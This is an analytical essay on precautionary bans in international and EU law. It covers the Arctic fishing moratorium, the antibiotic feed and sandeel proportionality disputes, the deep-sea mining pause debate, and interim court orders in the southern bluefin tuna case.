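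Ten parties signed the Central Arctic Ocean agreement in October 2018: Canada, China, Denmark (on behalf of Greenland and the Faroe Islands), the European Union, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It took effect on 25 June 2021 and covers about 2.8 million square kilometres. Parties may let their vessels fish there commercially only under measures set by a regional fisheries organisation or interim measures adopted by the parties themselves. Neither kind of measure existed when they signed, so the agreement is in effect a ban on commercial fishing.

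The parties also committed to a joint programme of research and monitoring to find out whether the area could support sustainable fishing. They must meet at least every two years to review the science. Exploratory fishing is allowed under strict conditions, including that it contribute to the research. The parties decide matters of substance by consensus, so any one of them can stop the others from opening a fishery under interim measures.

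The agreement lasts for an initial 16 years, until June 2037. It then renews for five years at a time unless a party formally objects, either at the last meeting before it expires or in writing at least six months ahead. A single party can therefore end the ban at a renewal date. The research is supposed to inform the decision, but completing it does not automatically lift the ban.

The ban cost unusually little. No fleet was working in the area and the parties did not expect commercial fishing to become viable soon, so nobody had to give up income or jobs. Agreement is much harder once an industry has quotas to defend, as the bluefin negotiations show. The ban binds only its parties, though these include the countries best placed to fish in the Arctic. The best argument for the ban is that it let governments agree on the conditions for fishing before anyone had invested in boats to do it.

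The Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to set limits for fish stocks that allow for uncertainty, decide in advance how they will respond if a stock reaches a limit, and carry out that response without waiting for better evidence. If an activity has not begun and its effects are unknown, states may also agree to ban it for a fixed period while they study those effects, and to continue the ban after that unless a party objects.

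## Two bans tested for proportionality: antibiotics in animal feed and North Sea sandeel

Most precautionary bans take income from someone, though the ban on fishing in the central Arctic did not. Businesses that lose money can argue that a ban is disproportionate, that is, that its protection does not justify its burden. Drug manufacturers made this argument against a European ban on certain antibiotics in animal feed. The European Union later made it against British bans on catching sandeel, a small fish that many seabirds eat. In both disputes, the authorities had acted on incomplete science.

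### Virginiamycin and the scientific committee

Farmers used to mix low doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals gain weight faster. One of these drugs, virginiamycin, was produced only by Pfizer Animal Health and is closely related to medicines that doctors wanted to keep for infections with *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium that can be dangerous to hospital patients. Some strains resist vancomycin, one of the last drugs that work against the bacterium.

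Regulators feared that virginiamycin would kill susceptible bacteria in the animals' guts and leave resistant ones to multiply. People would pick these up from meat or contact with animals, and the bacteria, or their resistance genes, would settle in human guts. Years later, a patient would fall ill and the related medicine would not work. Scientists had good evidence of resistance in farm animals, but much less evidence that it had passed to people and harmed them.

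Denmark banned virginiamycin as a growth promoter in January 1998, and the European Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition for advice. The committee said in July that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It found no new evidence that resistance had passed from animals to people in a way that would compromise treatment. In December the Council, where national ministers vote on EU law, still withdrew authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Its regulation required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, using new research and monitoring of resistance in animals.

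Pfizer sued with the support of associations of Spanish pig and beef farmers, according to the Spanish text of the Court of First Instance's judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002). Alpharma challenged the ban on another of the four antibiotics, and both companies asked the court to suspend the regulation while it considered their cases. The court's president refused in June 1999, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) reported.

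### What the court required of the Council

The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban on 11 September 2002. The EU treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy, and the judges held that it also applies to health measures in farm policy. They therefore did not need to decide whether it was customary international law, and could concentrate on what a legislature must do to comply with it.

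The court ruled that a government may not ban a product because of a purely hypothetical risk, meaning one based on unverified conjecture. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of a risk, though they need not prove that it is real or show how large it is. A government also may not insist on zero risk, a standard no product could meet. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), scientists must assess the risk as thoroughly as possible, and politicians then decide how much risk society should accept.

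Pfizer's best argument was that the Council had ignored its own expert committee. The judges held that the Council could depart from the committee's opinion, because the committee had scientific authority but no democratic mandate. But the Council had to give specific reasons, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion.

The judges found that the Council had done this. It had used parts of the committee's analysis and reports from other bodies, including one from a 1997 World Health Organization meeting that recommended ending the use of growth promoters that could cause resistance to human medicines. The Council also disagreed with the committee less than Pfizer suggested. The committee had found no immediate risk in Denmark, whereas the Council was worried that medicines would gradually stop working across Europe. The court accepted that the Council did not have to wait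 until patients stopped responding to treatment.

The duty to give reasons still leaves politicians room to pick the most convenient parts of an expert report. The Council banned bacitracin zinc, the antibiotic in Alpharma's case, without an opinion from the committee. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the same judges of the Court of First Instance upheld that ban too. They said that institutions could skip the committee only in exceptional circumstances, and only with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

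The court tested proportionality by asking only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate. Pfizer argued that the Council could have waited for more research or chosen a milder measure, and that farmers would bear heavy costs. The judges answered that farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, though sometimes at greater expense, and that the Council could reasonably put public health first. They treated weighing costs against benefits as part of proportionality, but left the weighing to the Council.

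Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that virginiamycin resistance in *E. faecium* from Danish broiler chickens had fallen from about 66 per cent in 1997 to 34 per cent in 2000. The decline supports the claim that antibiotics in feed promote resistance in animals' bacteria, the first step in the feared harm to patients, but it does not show how many patients, if any, the ban protected. The EU ended the use of all remaining antibiotic growth promoters in 2006.

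### The Commission's criteria and the pesticide cases

In February 2000, while Pfizer's case was pending, the Commission published a communication on how it would use the precautionary principle. It said that a precautionary measure should be

- proportionate to the chosen level of protection;
- non-discriminatory;
- consistent with similar measures already in place;
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
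- open to review as new scientific data appear;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response to a risk, but warned that a ban will often be excessive. It said the examination of costs should include an economic analysis where feasible, and that governments could also consider whether a measure would work and whether the public would accept it.

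In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through a plant into its pollen and nectar, after the European Food Safety Authority identified risks to bees and gaps in the data. Bayer CropScience, which sold two of them, challenged the restrictions and lost in the General Court in 2018. On the same day, the court annulled similar restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not examined the costs and benefits, as the fourth criterion requires.

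In the neonicotinoids case, the Commission had made an assessment, and the General Court did not require much detail. Officials only had to inform themselves of the likely effects of acting and of not acting, and take them into account. They did not need precise estimates where these were impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Bayer appealed, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dismissed the appeal on 6 May 2021. Bayer argued that the Commission should have waited for new guidance on testing the effects of pesticides on bees. The judges replied that a government need not postpone a measure merely because ongoing studies might change the scientific picture. They also said that an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be expected where uncertainty is the reason for acting. The Court of First Instance's demand for an assessment "as thorough as possible" therefore depends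 on what scientists can do in the time available.

EU pesticide law made the Commission's task easier. A manufacturer must show that its product is safe enough before the Commission approves it. To withdraw or restrict an approval, the Commission needed solid evidence that raised reasonable doubt about the product's safety, but not proof of harm.

### The closure of the sandeel fishery

Sandeel spend much of their lives buried in sandbanks, and few move to another bank once they have settled. Boats catch them between April and July, and factories turn them into fishmeal and oil. Sandeel are also an important food for puffins, kittiwakes, seals and larger fish. Kittiwakes feeding chicks cannot fly far, so they need sandeel near their nests.

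The EU closed an area off north-east England and eastern Scotland to sandeel boats in 2000, after seabirds there bred poorly. Britain kept that closure after leaving the EU and stopped giving its own boats a sandeel quota in 2021. From 26 March 2024 it banned sandeel fishing in all English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters. More than 99 per cent of the value of sandeel caught in English waters had gone to EU boats, mostly Danish, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025). The British government estimated that closing English waters would cost foreign vessels £354 million over ten years. The Scottish government's estimate for its own waters was £32.8 million.

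Three British scientific agencies had advised the government on the English ban, using a computer model of the marine food web called Ecopath with Ecosim. Modellers enter the total weight of each group of animals, what each group eats and how much fishing fleets remove, then change the amount of fishing to see the effect on every group. The North Sea version dates from 2007, and an ICES working group approved a later version in 2015. The agencies updated the data to 2020 and simulated an end to sandeel fishing in British waters.

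Over about ten years, the simulated total weight of seabirds rose by 4 to 8 per cent and that of seals by 2 to 5 per cent. Whales gained little because they ate other prey when sandeel were scarce. These modest gains are averages for the whole North Sea, so they do not show how much a particular seabird colony would benefit.

The Scottish government relied on a separate, more cautious review. It found that temperature, predators and other natural influences affected sandeel numbers in Scottish waters more than fishing did. It linked the fishery to poor breeding by kittiwakes but found limited evidence of a similar link for other seabirds. It still concluded that leaving more sandeel in the sea was a key way to help seabird populations withstand other pressures.

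The EU and Britain had jointly asked ICES how its advice took account of predators. ICES replied that its reference points for sandeel protected the stock, but that nobody had checked whether they left enough food for particular predators. It also recommended evaluating whether governments could target closures for the most benefit at the least cost.

### The dispute over the model

In October 2024 the EU took the bans to arbitration under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the treaty that has governed its relations with Britain since Brexit. The agreement requires the parties to base fisheries decisions on "the best available scientific advice", and to have regard to the principle that conservation measures should be proportionate and non-discriminatory. A tribunal of three arbitrators heard the case, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered it.

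The EU's main scientific objection was to the model. It argued that the model misestimated how heavily fleets fished sandeel, partly by omitting Norwegian catches. It said the model also lumped together sandeel of different ages and sizes, grouped seabirds too broadly, and did not account for where predators fed. The EU added that few boats fished within range of breeding seabirds, and that predatory fish ate far more sandeel than boats, birds and marine mammals took combined.

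On 28 April 2025 the tribunal unanimously rejected this claim. Howe, Bruc and Maltese Zuffo (2025) explain in *Fishing in Uncharted Waters* that the tribunal's criteria for sound advice were similar to those the WTO Appellate Body applied in the hormones dispute. Advice must be objective, transparent, evidence-based and methodologically rigorous, and the measure must have a rational link to it. The best available advice includes advice that a government could reasonably have obtained, so a government cannot rely on a weak study if it could reasonably have obtained a better one.

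The EU could have won by showing either that better evidence would have led to better advice or that the existing advice was clearly faulty, and it chose to argue the second. The arbitrators examined its criticisms in detail and accepted that the model had weaknesses, but found that the EU had not proved that any of them made a material difference to the conclusions. For example, it had not shown how including Norwegian catches would have changed the results. The arbitrators also thought Britain could not reasonably have obtained the data on where predators fed.

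This material-error test favours governments, because a challenger may have to rerun a complex model to show that a flaw matters. A test that let any flaw defeat a ban would be harsher on governments, since every ecosystem model simplifies the sea and a challenger could always find something missing.

Britain argued that precaution justified the bans even if the scientific advice was inadequate, and the EU replied that precaution could not make up for flawed evidence. The tribunal did not have to settle this dispute, because it had found the advice good enough. It said that precaution can apply where scientific advice is inconclusive or inadequate, but cannot replace that advice. Howe and colleagues read these remarks as affirming a duty to act against a plausible risk to conservation. The remarks are weak authority for such a duty because they did not decide the case.

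### Where the English ban fell short

The tribunal assessed proportionality in three steps. It asked whether each ban could contribute to its environmental objective, whether the ban was a genuine means to that end, and whether the government had weighed the likely benefits against the economic and social costs. The two sides disagreed only about the third step.

Under the agreement, British and EU boats had full access to fish in each other's waters during an adjustment period that lasted until 30 June 2026. The negotiators meant this period to soften the effects of Brexit, especially for EU fleets. The English ban removed part of that access two years early. The British government had estimated the cost to foreign boats, but the tribunal found that the government had not considered their rights during the adjustment period when it weighed costs against benefits. The Scottish government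 had considered both the costs and the adjustment period, so the tribunal upheld its ban.

The tribunal therefore ruled the English ban inconsistent with the duty to have regard to proportionality. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025) records that the tribunal held Britain had consequently also breached its duty to give EU boats full access. Although the bans hurt EU boats far more than British ones, the tribunal rejected the claim of discrimination because the bans applied to every vessel and their unequal effect followed from a legitimate aim.

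Howe and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to what each government had considered, not to cost, although the Scottish ban cost less than a tenth as much as the English one. They describe the English failure as a procedural defect that a new decision could correct. The tribunal did not hold that £354 million was too much to pay for the expected gain in seabirds.

### Britain's second decision

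In its account of the result, carried by EU Reporter (2025), the European Commission emphasised that the ban was disproportionate and that Britain had to comply immediately. The UK government instead emphasised that the tribunal had accepted its science, and said it did not have to reverse the closure.

Officials at Defra, Britain's environment department, prepared a new decision. Defra's *Sandeel advice May 2025* (2025) set out the treaty's principles and the right of access during the adjustment period. Defra's *De minimis assessment 2025* (2025) added economic data from after the closure and addressed some of the tribunal's concerns.

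The basis for the decision changed on 19 May 2025, when Britain and the EU agreed to extend access to each other's waters until 2038. Defra's *Sandeel advice June 2025* (2025) concluded that the existing ten-year cost estimate, which ran to 2033, covered enough of the new period. Officials thought that a new assessment would be disproportionate and very unlikely to change the outcome. On 25 June 2025 the government announced that it had completed its review and that English waters would stay closed to sandeel fishing.

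This was a weak test of the ban, because the British government was reconsidering it while keeping it in force. The tribunal's ruling may have changed little for Danish crews, but it obliged the government to set out, on their losses and rights, reasoning that the EU could then challenge.

### How closely the judges looked

The sandeel tribunal examined the science in more technical detail than the Court of First Instance did in Pfizer's case. The tribunal worked through the assumptions of a particular model, while the court concentrated on whether the Council had good reasons to depart from its committee. In both cases the challenger had to show a serious error, and the judges did not decide who was right about the science. The Council had the harder task because it was rejecting its main advisers' conclusion, while the British and Scottish governments were following theirs.

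On costs, the Court of First Instance gave the Council wide freedom because human health was at stake. The sandeel tribunal asked the British government for a more specific weighing of costs and benefits, because the ban limited rights that Britain had granted to the EU by treaty only a few years earlier. The fipronil judgment came closest to the sandeel ruling, because in both cases the authority lost for what it had failed to consider. Whether a ban survives may therefore depend more on how carefully the government keeps records than on how much the ban costs. Judges who look only at the process avoid deciding how much a seabird or a working antibiotic is worth, but they may also uphold a ban whose costs outweigh its benefits.

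Under these decisions, a government may ban an established activity before anyone has proved harm if the best scientific advice it can reasonably obtain supports a finding of risk. It may depart from its own experts if it gives scientific reasons of comparable quality. Before imposing the ban, it must also weigh the likely benefits against the losses, including any loss of rights it has promised to those who will bear them.

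## The proposed pause on deep-sea mining

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, though companies have spent years preparing to, so a pause would not close any working mines. By the end of July 2026, 46 states wanted to delay mining until scientists know more about the damage it would do. Supporters of a pause often cite a 2011 advisory opinion on what states must do when evidence of a risk is incomplete.

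### The seabed as common heritage

Mining companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese and take millions of years to form. Most lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, on or half-buried in mud several kilometres down. A mining vehicle would crawl across the seabed, collecting the nodules along with the top layer of mud, and a pipe would carry them to a ship. The vehicle would stir up clouds of sediment and remove the only hard surface many animals there can attach to.

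The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage" of humankind. No state may claim any of it, and states must share the benefits of mining fairly, with particular regard to developing countries. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining there on behalf of its 172 members. An Assembly of all members sets general policy. A Council of 36 members approves contracts and negotiates rules, with advice from a Legal and Technical Commission of experts.

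A company needs a sponsoring state, an ISA member that takes responsibility for supervising it. Under an exploration contract, the company may survey the seabed and test equipment but not mine commercially. The ISA has issued 31 such contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Commercial mining, which the treaty calls exploitation, requires a separate approval. The ISA began drafting rules for it in 2014 and has not finished. No company has applied to the ISA to start commercial mining.

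### The 2011 advisory opinion

Nauru, a small Pacific island state, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared that it could not pay for an accident. At its suggestion, the ISA's Council asked the eleven-judge Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsoring states must do and when they are liable. The Chamber answered unanimously on 1 February 2011 in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011).

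The ISA's exploration regulations for two kinds of mineral deposit, including nodules, required sponsoring states and the ISA itself to apply the precautionary approach "as reflected in Principle 15". The Chamber held that the regulations had turned this non-binding statement in the Rio Declaration into a binding obligation. The regulations also adopted Principle 15's conditions about damage and cost. They covered only prospecting and exploration, but the Chamber expected the ISA to repeat or develop the duty in its rules for commercial mining, which it has not yet adopted.

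The Chamber held that precaution is required by the regulations and is also an integral part of due diligence, the duty to make a proper effort to prevent harm. Judges have since applied this duty to climate change. A sponsoring state must do its utmost to make its contractor comply, but it need not guarantee compliance. The required effort increases with the risk, and the Chamber thought commercial mining riskier than exploration. It can also increase as new knowledge makes old safeguards look inadequate.

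According to the Chamber, this duty applies where scientific evidence about an activity's potential harm is insufficient "but where there are plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregarded those risks would breach its duty of due diligence. The Chamber did not define "plausible indications". The phrase requires less than proof and probably less than a completed risk assessment, but a state must still be able to point to something that suggests harm. The Chamber did not say that the harm must be serious, although a state would find it hard to justify a costly response to trivial harm.

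The opinion is less specific about how states must respond. They must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent damage, but the Chamber did not say when these include refusing permission to mine. It said states must ensure that contractors assess environmental impacts beforehand, a duty it found in customary international law as well as in UNCLOS. It also described how contractors and states should compare mined zones with similar untouched zones. Both steps suggest that the judges expected precautions to accompany activity on the seabed, not necessarily to rule it out.

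Campaigners read the duty more strictly. Lawyers at ELAW, an environmental law network, advised Pacific island groups that the precautionary principle could lead only to a moratorium on mining in their countries' own waters. The Environmental Justice Foundation (EJF) argues from the Chamber's words "plausible indications" that the ISA's Council must not authorise mining. The campaigners' conclusion does not follow from the Chamber's words alone, because it also requires evidence that milder measures, such as smaller mines or protected zones, would fail to prevent the harm.

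The Chamber observed that the growing number of treaties containing the precautionary approach "has initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", but it did not say that the trend was complete. A commentary published by the American Society of International Law described this as perhaps the Chamber's most significant remark about precaution. If the approach became customary law, it could bind a state that had never joined UNCLOS, such as the United States.

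The judges also considered whether poorer states have lighter duties. They held that the general duty of due diligence is the same for every sponsoring state, because companies might otherwise seek out sponsors "of convenience" with lax controls. But the precautionary duty in the regulations may be stricter for developed states, since Principle 15 refers to states' capabilities. This matters because The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. A small state may struggle to judge the science of a contractor with far more money and expertise.

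### What disturbance experiments have found

Scientists have tested the effects of mining by disturbing small patches of seabed and returning years later. The longest record comes from a 1979 mining trial in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Daniel Jones and colleagues reported in 2025 that tracks from the trial were still there after 44 years. Several groups of animals had begun to return, but many larger animals remained scarce. The sediment cloud from the trial had little lasting effect.

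In 1989, German scientists began the DISCOL experiment in the Pacific's Peru Basin by dragging a plough 78 times across a circle of about 11 square kilometres, burying nodules without removing them. Erik Simon-Lledó and colleagues found 26 years later that animals feeding on particles in the water were still scarcer in the ploughed areas, though those feeding on the mud no longer were. In a 2020 study of the site, Tobias Vonnahme and colleagues found that microbial activity was up to four times lower in disturbed mud. They estimated that the microbes' role in the ecosystem would take more than 50 years to recover.

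The Metals Company tested a collector vehicle in 2022 and lifted about 3,000 tonnes of nodules to a ship. Eva Stewart and colleagues, whose work the company funded, sampled the seabed over the two years before the test and again two months after it. They reported in 2025 that, inside the vehicle's tracks, the density of small animals in the mud had fallen by 37 per cent and the number of species by 32 per cent. Where the sediment cloud had settled, the animals were as numerous as before, but the balance between species had changed. Populations also varied naturally during the study, so researchers who relied on a short survey before mining could mistake natural change for damage, or damage for natural change.

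These results are easily enough to count as plausible indications of risk, since they show damage that can last for decades. They are much weaker evidence of how mining would affect a whole region. The DISCOL site was about one six-thousandth of the area in which The Metals Company now seeks a US mining permit, and a commercial mine would operate for years. Larger sediment clouds might do more harm than the small ones in these tests, and animals might return more slowly if the nearest undisturbed seabed were far away. Only a much larger test could measure those effects directly, and it would cause some of the damage that a pause is meant to prevent.

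### Nauru and the two-year rule

A 1994 agreement implementing the seabed part of UNCLOS was meant to stop states from blocking mining by never finishing the rules. If a state's company intends to apply to mine, the state may ask the Council to complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under the treaty's general provisions and any provisional rules. States disagree about whether the Council could still refuse.

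Nauru used this rule in a letter of 25 June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The ISA treated the request as effective from 9 July, and the Council missed the deadline two years later. On 21 July 2023, the International Seabed Authority (2023) reiterated that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without rules. If a company applied before the rules were in place, the Secretary-General would have to tell Council members within three business days, and the Council would return to the question before the Commission finished its review.

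The 2023 decision did not declare a moratorium, and the ISA's voting rules would make one difficult to maintain against an actual application. A single Council member can hold up the mining rules, because the Council must adopt them by consensus. But if the Commission recommends an application, the Council can normally reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If the Council takes no decision in time, the application is approved.

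### The campaign and its conditions

Palau launched an alliance for a moratorium at a UN ocean conference in 2022. The number of supporting governments reached 32 in 2024 and 37 by October 2025, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Deep-Sea Mining Could Complicate Fishing and Other Marine Activities* (2025). Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of Congo brought the number to 46 in July 2026. These governments, about a quarter of the International Seabed Authority's members, variously support a ban, a moratorium or a "precautionary pause". Separately, Norway has stopped issuing licences for its own seabed until at least the end of 2029.

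The pause would apply to commercial mining but not to exploration. France and Germany support it but still hold exploration contracts, and in July 2026 the Council extended one of Germany's. Their position is consistent if exploration produces the missing knowledge, though the contracts also keep both countries well placed to mine later.

The supporters' central demand is for enough basic knowledge of deep-sea life to measure what mining does to it. In 2026 the ISA's members were still discussing what that would involve. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes the main proposals:

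- Ireland wanted threshold values for biodiversity and habitat loss as well as for toxicity, cloudy water, noise and light.
- The African Group wanted measurable limits linked to mandatory responses, including suspension of mining.
- Vanuatu wanted a list of the most important scientific gaps and a transparent way to judge whether the evidence was adequate. Its concerns included the effects of mining on tuna fisheries.

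Vanuatu's proposal addressed the hardest part of the campaign for a pause, which is deciding how much evidence would be enough to end it. Informal talks on the proposal distinguished the best available science from sufficient evidence, because the best available science may still be too weak to support a decision. Delegates did not agree on how much evidence would be sufficient, and will return to the subject in 2027. Until they agree, nobody could say that the condition for ending a pause had been met. The Central Arctic Ocean fishing ban avoids this problem because it has a renewal date.

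The ISA adopted neither a moratorium nor mining rules at its 2025 and 2026 sessions. The Assembly also did not agree on a general policy for protecting the marine environment. In March 2025, delegates agreed that the rules should refer to preventing "harmful effects" instead of only "serious harm", which would make them more protective than Principle 15.

### The case against a pause

Gerard Barron, chief executive of The Metals Company, said in a statement quoted in *NOAA OKs First Deep-Sea Mining Plan For Critical Minerals In Pacific Ocean* (2026) that 15 years of work on its project had given the company "sufficient information" to start commercial operations responsibly. The company has shared data with an ISA database, so others can examine part of this claim. But the Commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council in 2026 that many contractors still needed to explain how their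 studies would support environmental assessments.

Eriksen's report also contained the best argument against waiting. Many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had promised, and they blamed the lack of mining rules. If companies pay for much of the research, an indefinite pause could slow the work it is meant to allow time for. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition (2026), an alliance of campaign groups, answers that a pause would make room for research independent of commercial interests. Governments would have to fund those expeditions themselves, and a moratorium alone would not oblige them to.

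Supporters of mining also say that seabed metal would do less environmental harm than mines on land, which destroy forests and pollute rivers. This is true only if seabed mines replace mines on land instead of adding to them, and the comparison also depends on how much mining damages the seabed, which scientists are still trying to measure. Some governments want a source of metal that China does not control. But China's strength is largely in refining, and it refined 78 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2024, so nodules would reduce dependence on China only if companies also built refineries elsewhere.

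For some developing states, a pause postpones income from a resource that belongs to everyone under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Nauru has pressed most persistently for mining rules. China argues that the International Seabed Authority (ISA) cannot bring its own mining arm, the Enterprise, into effective operation without them. But one delegate doubted in 2026 that mining would earn the ISA much, and the ISA may have to compensate countries whose mines on land lose business.

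Opus Oceani, an observer organisation, objected to Vanuatu's proposal on the ground that science is never certain. The objection would be sound against a demand for certainty, but Vanuatu asked for less. Scientists could, for example, measure how far a sediment cloud spreads without claiming to know every effect on the ocean.

### American licences outside the ISA

The United States has not ratified UNCLOS and attends the ISA as an observer. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allows the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress intended the law as a temporary measure while countries negotiated the treaty. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, two of which Lockheed Martin still holds. As of July 2026, it had never issued a permit for commercial mining.

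In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission to mine under American law. President Trump signed an executive order on 24 April telling officials to speed up such applications. In January 2026 NOAA allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for both the next day and raised its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

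At least seven companies have applied since the order. Alberts and Alegría calculate in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the areas companies hold or have applied for under American law in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone equal about half of what the ISA has allocated there. Some of these areas overlap with ISA contracts, and others with about 80,000 square kilometres that the ISA reserves for its Enterprise and developing countries.

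NOAA holds that mining the international seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which states may exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. The ISA's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said in 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law, and the European Commission also disputes the American position. The United States has a stronger argument against the precautionary duties in the 2011 opinion, because the Chamber derived them from the ISA's regulations and from sponsoring states' duties under UNCLOS, neither of which binds a country outside the treaty.

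Under American law, NOAA must find that mining cannot reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on the environment, prepare an environmental impact statement, and invite public comment. But its officials have orders to move quickly. By September 2026 NOAA had certified a separate application by The Metals Company to explore about 122,000 square kilometres. Certification meant that NOAA found the company and its plans adequate, but it had not yet granted the licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says that NOAA had not published any of the relevant studies.

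NOAA expected to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the combined application, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The environmental review would come after certification. Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that a senior NOAA official promised a first commercial permit within a year. The United States has also begun leasing seabed in its own waters, off American Samoa, where the ISA has no authority.

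ISA members still have some influence over a company that mines under an American permit. Under UNCLOS, they must not recognise rights that anyone acquires in the international seabed outside its rules, so they could refuse to let the metal into their ports or refineries. That could matter to The Metals Company, which has considered processing nodules overseas and still holds ISA contracts through Nauru and Tonga.

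So far the members have used little of this influence. In 2025 the Council opened an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. NORI and its Tongan sister company challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the ISA to explain its procedures to the two companies and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. Two days later the Council took up NORI's request to extend its exploration contract, and it approved the extension. Several members said that the extension did not affect the inquiry. The Assembly then failed to agree on asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion about mining outside the ISA.

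The pause has not become a rule, but no company had begun commercial mining by late 2026, partly because companies were still waiting for permits and developing equipment. The members' failure to finish the rules kept mining from starting under the ISA, but it also gave The Metals Company a reason to seek permission elsewhere. Unlike the Arctic fishing ban, the seabed regime does not include the United States, the only country known to accept applications to mine outside the ISA.

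Under the 2011 opinion, a state that sponsors a hazardous activity must take precautions once there are plausible indications of potential risk, even if the evidence is insufficient to show how great the harm would be. The duty becomes stricter as the activity becomes riskier, but it does not specifically require a halt. States that want a halt must agree on it separately, decide what evidence would end it, and persuade any country that could authorise the activity on its own to join.

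## Interim court orders on disputed science

A state can sometimes ask an international court to stop another state's risky activity, but a judgment may take years, and the activity may cause harm in the meantime. Courts can therefore issue interim orders, formally called provisional measures, to protect the parties' rights until they decide the case. Judges often rule on these requests within weeks, before hearing the full evidence, so a state seeking an order against an environmental hazard is asking them to act while experts still disagree.

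### The test for an interim order

The ICJ and ITLOS apply similar tests. The state that wants the order must show that

- the court appears to have jurisdiction, which in international law depends on the consent of both states;
- the rights it claims are plausible, though it need not yet prove them;
- the activity could cause those rights irreparable harm, which no later judgment or payment could undo;
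- the matter is urgent, because the harm could happen before the final decision.

The ICJ made plausibility an express condition in 2009, and a special chamber of ITLOS followed in 2015. UNCLOS also lets a tribunal act to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment", a ground that the ICJ's rules lack. But many UNCLOS disputes go to arbitration, and ITLOS then covers only the period until the parties have appointed arbitrators who can take over. A state seeking an order from ITLOS in such a dispute must therefore show that the harm is likely within a few weeks or months.

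None of these conditions requires proof that the harm will occur. Tullio Treves, an ITLOS judge, wrote in 1999 that a precautionary approach is inherent in the idea of provisional measures. But the urgency condition adds a time limit that Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration lacks. A pollutant that might ruin a fishery in thirty years could justify precaution under Principle 15 without giving a court reason to act now.

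Interim orders are binding. UNCLOS requires states to comply with them promptly. The ICJ's statute says only that the court may "indicate" measures, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether that created a duty to comply. In March 1999 the ICJ told the United States to do all it could to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and Arizona executed him the same day. When the court decided Germany's case in June 2001, it held that its interim orders bind the parties. The court cannot enforce these orders itself.

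### The southern bluefin tuna order

Australia, Japan and New Zealand managed southern bluefin tuna through a joint commission. They had last agreed on yearly catches of 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand, but disagreed on whether the stock was recovering. In 1998 Japan began an experimental fishing programme, with catches on top of its allocation, and planned three more annual rounds. It argued that it needed the extra fishing to estimate more reliably how well the stock could recover. The research meant to reduce the uncertainty therefore added to the suspected harm.

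Australia and New Zealand began arbitration and, on 30 July 1999, asked ITLOS to order Japan to stop the experiments at once and give up quota equal to the tuna it had already caught in them. They also asked that all three countries follow the precautionary principle until the arbitrators decided. Japan replied that the dispute was about science, not law. It proposed six months of negotiation, after which independent scientists would settle any remaining disagreements.

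In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the parties agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. They disagreed about whether existing limits had helped and whether the experimental catches would endanger the stock. The judges said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but found that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock, and that measures were urgent.

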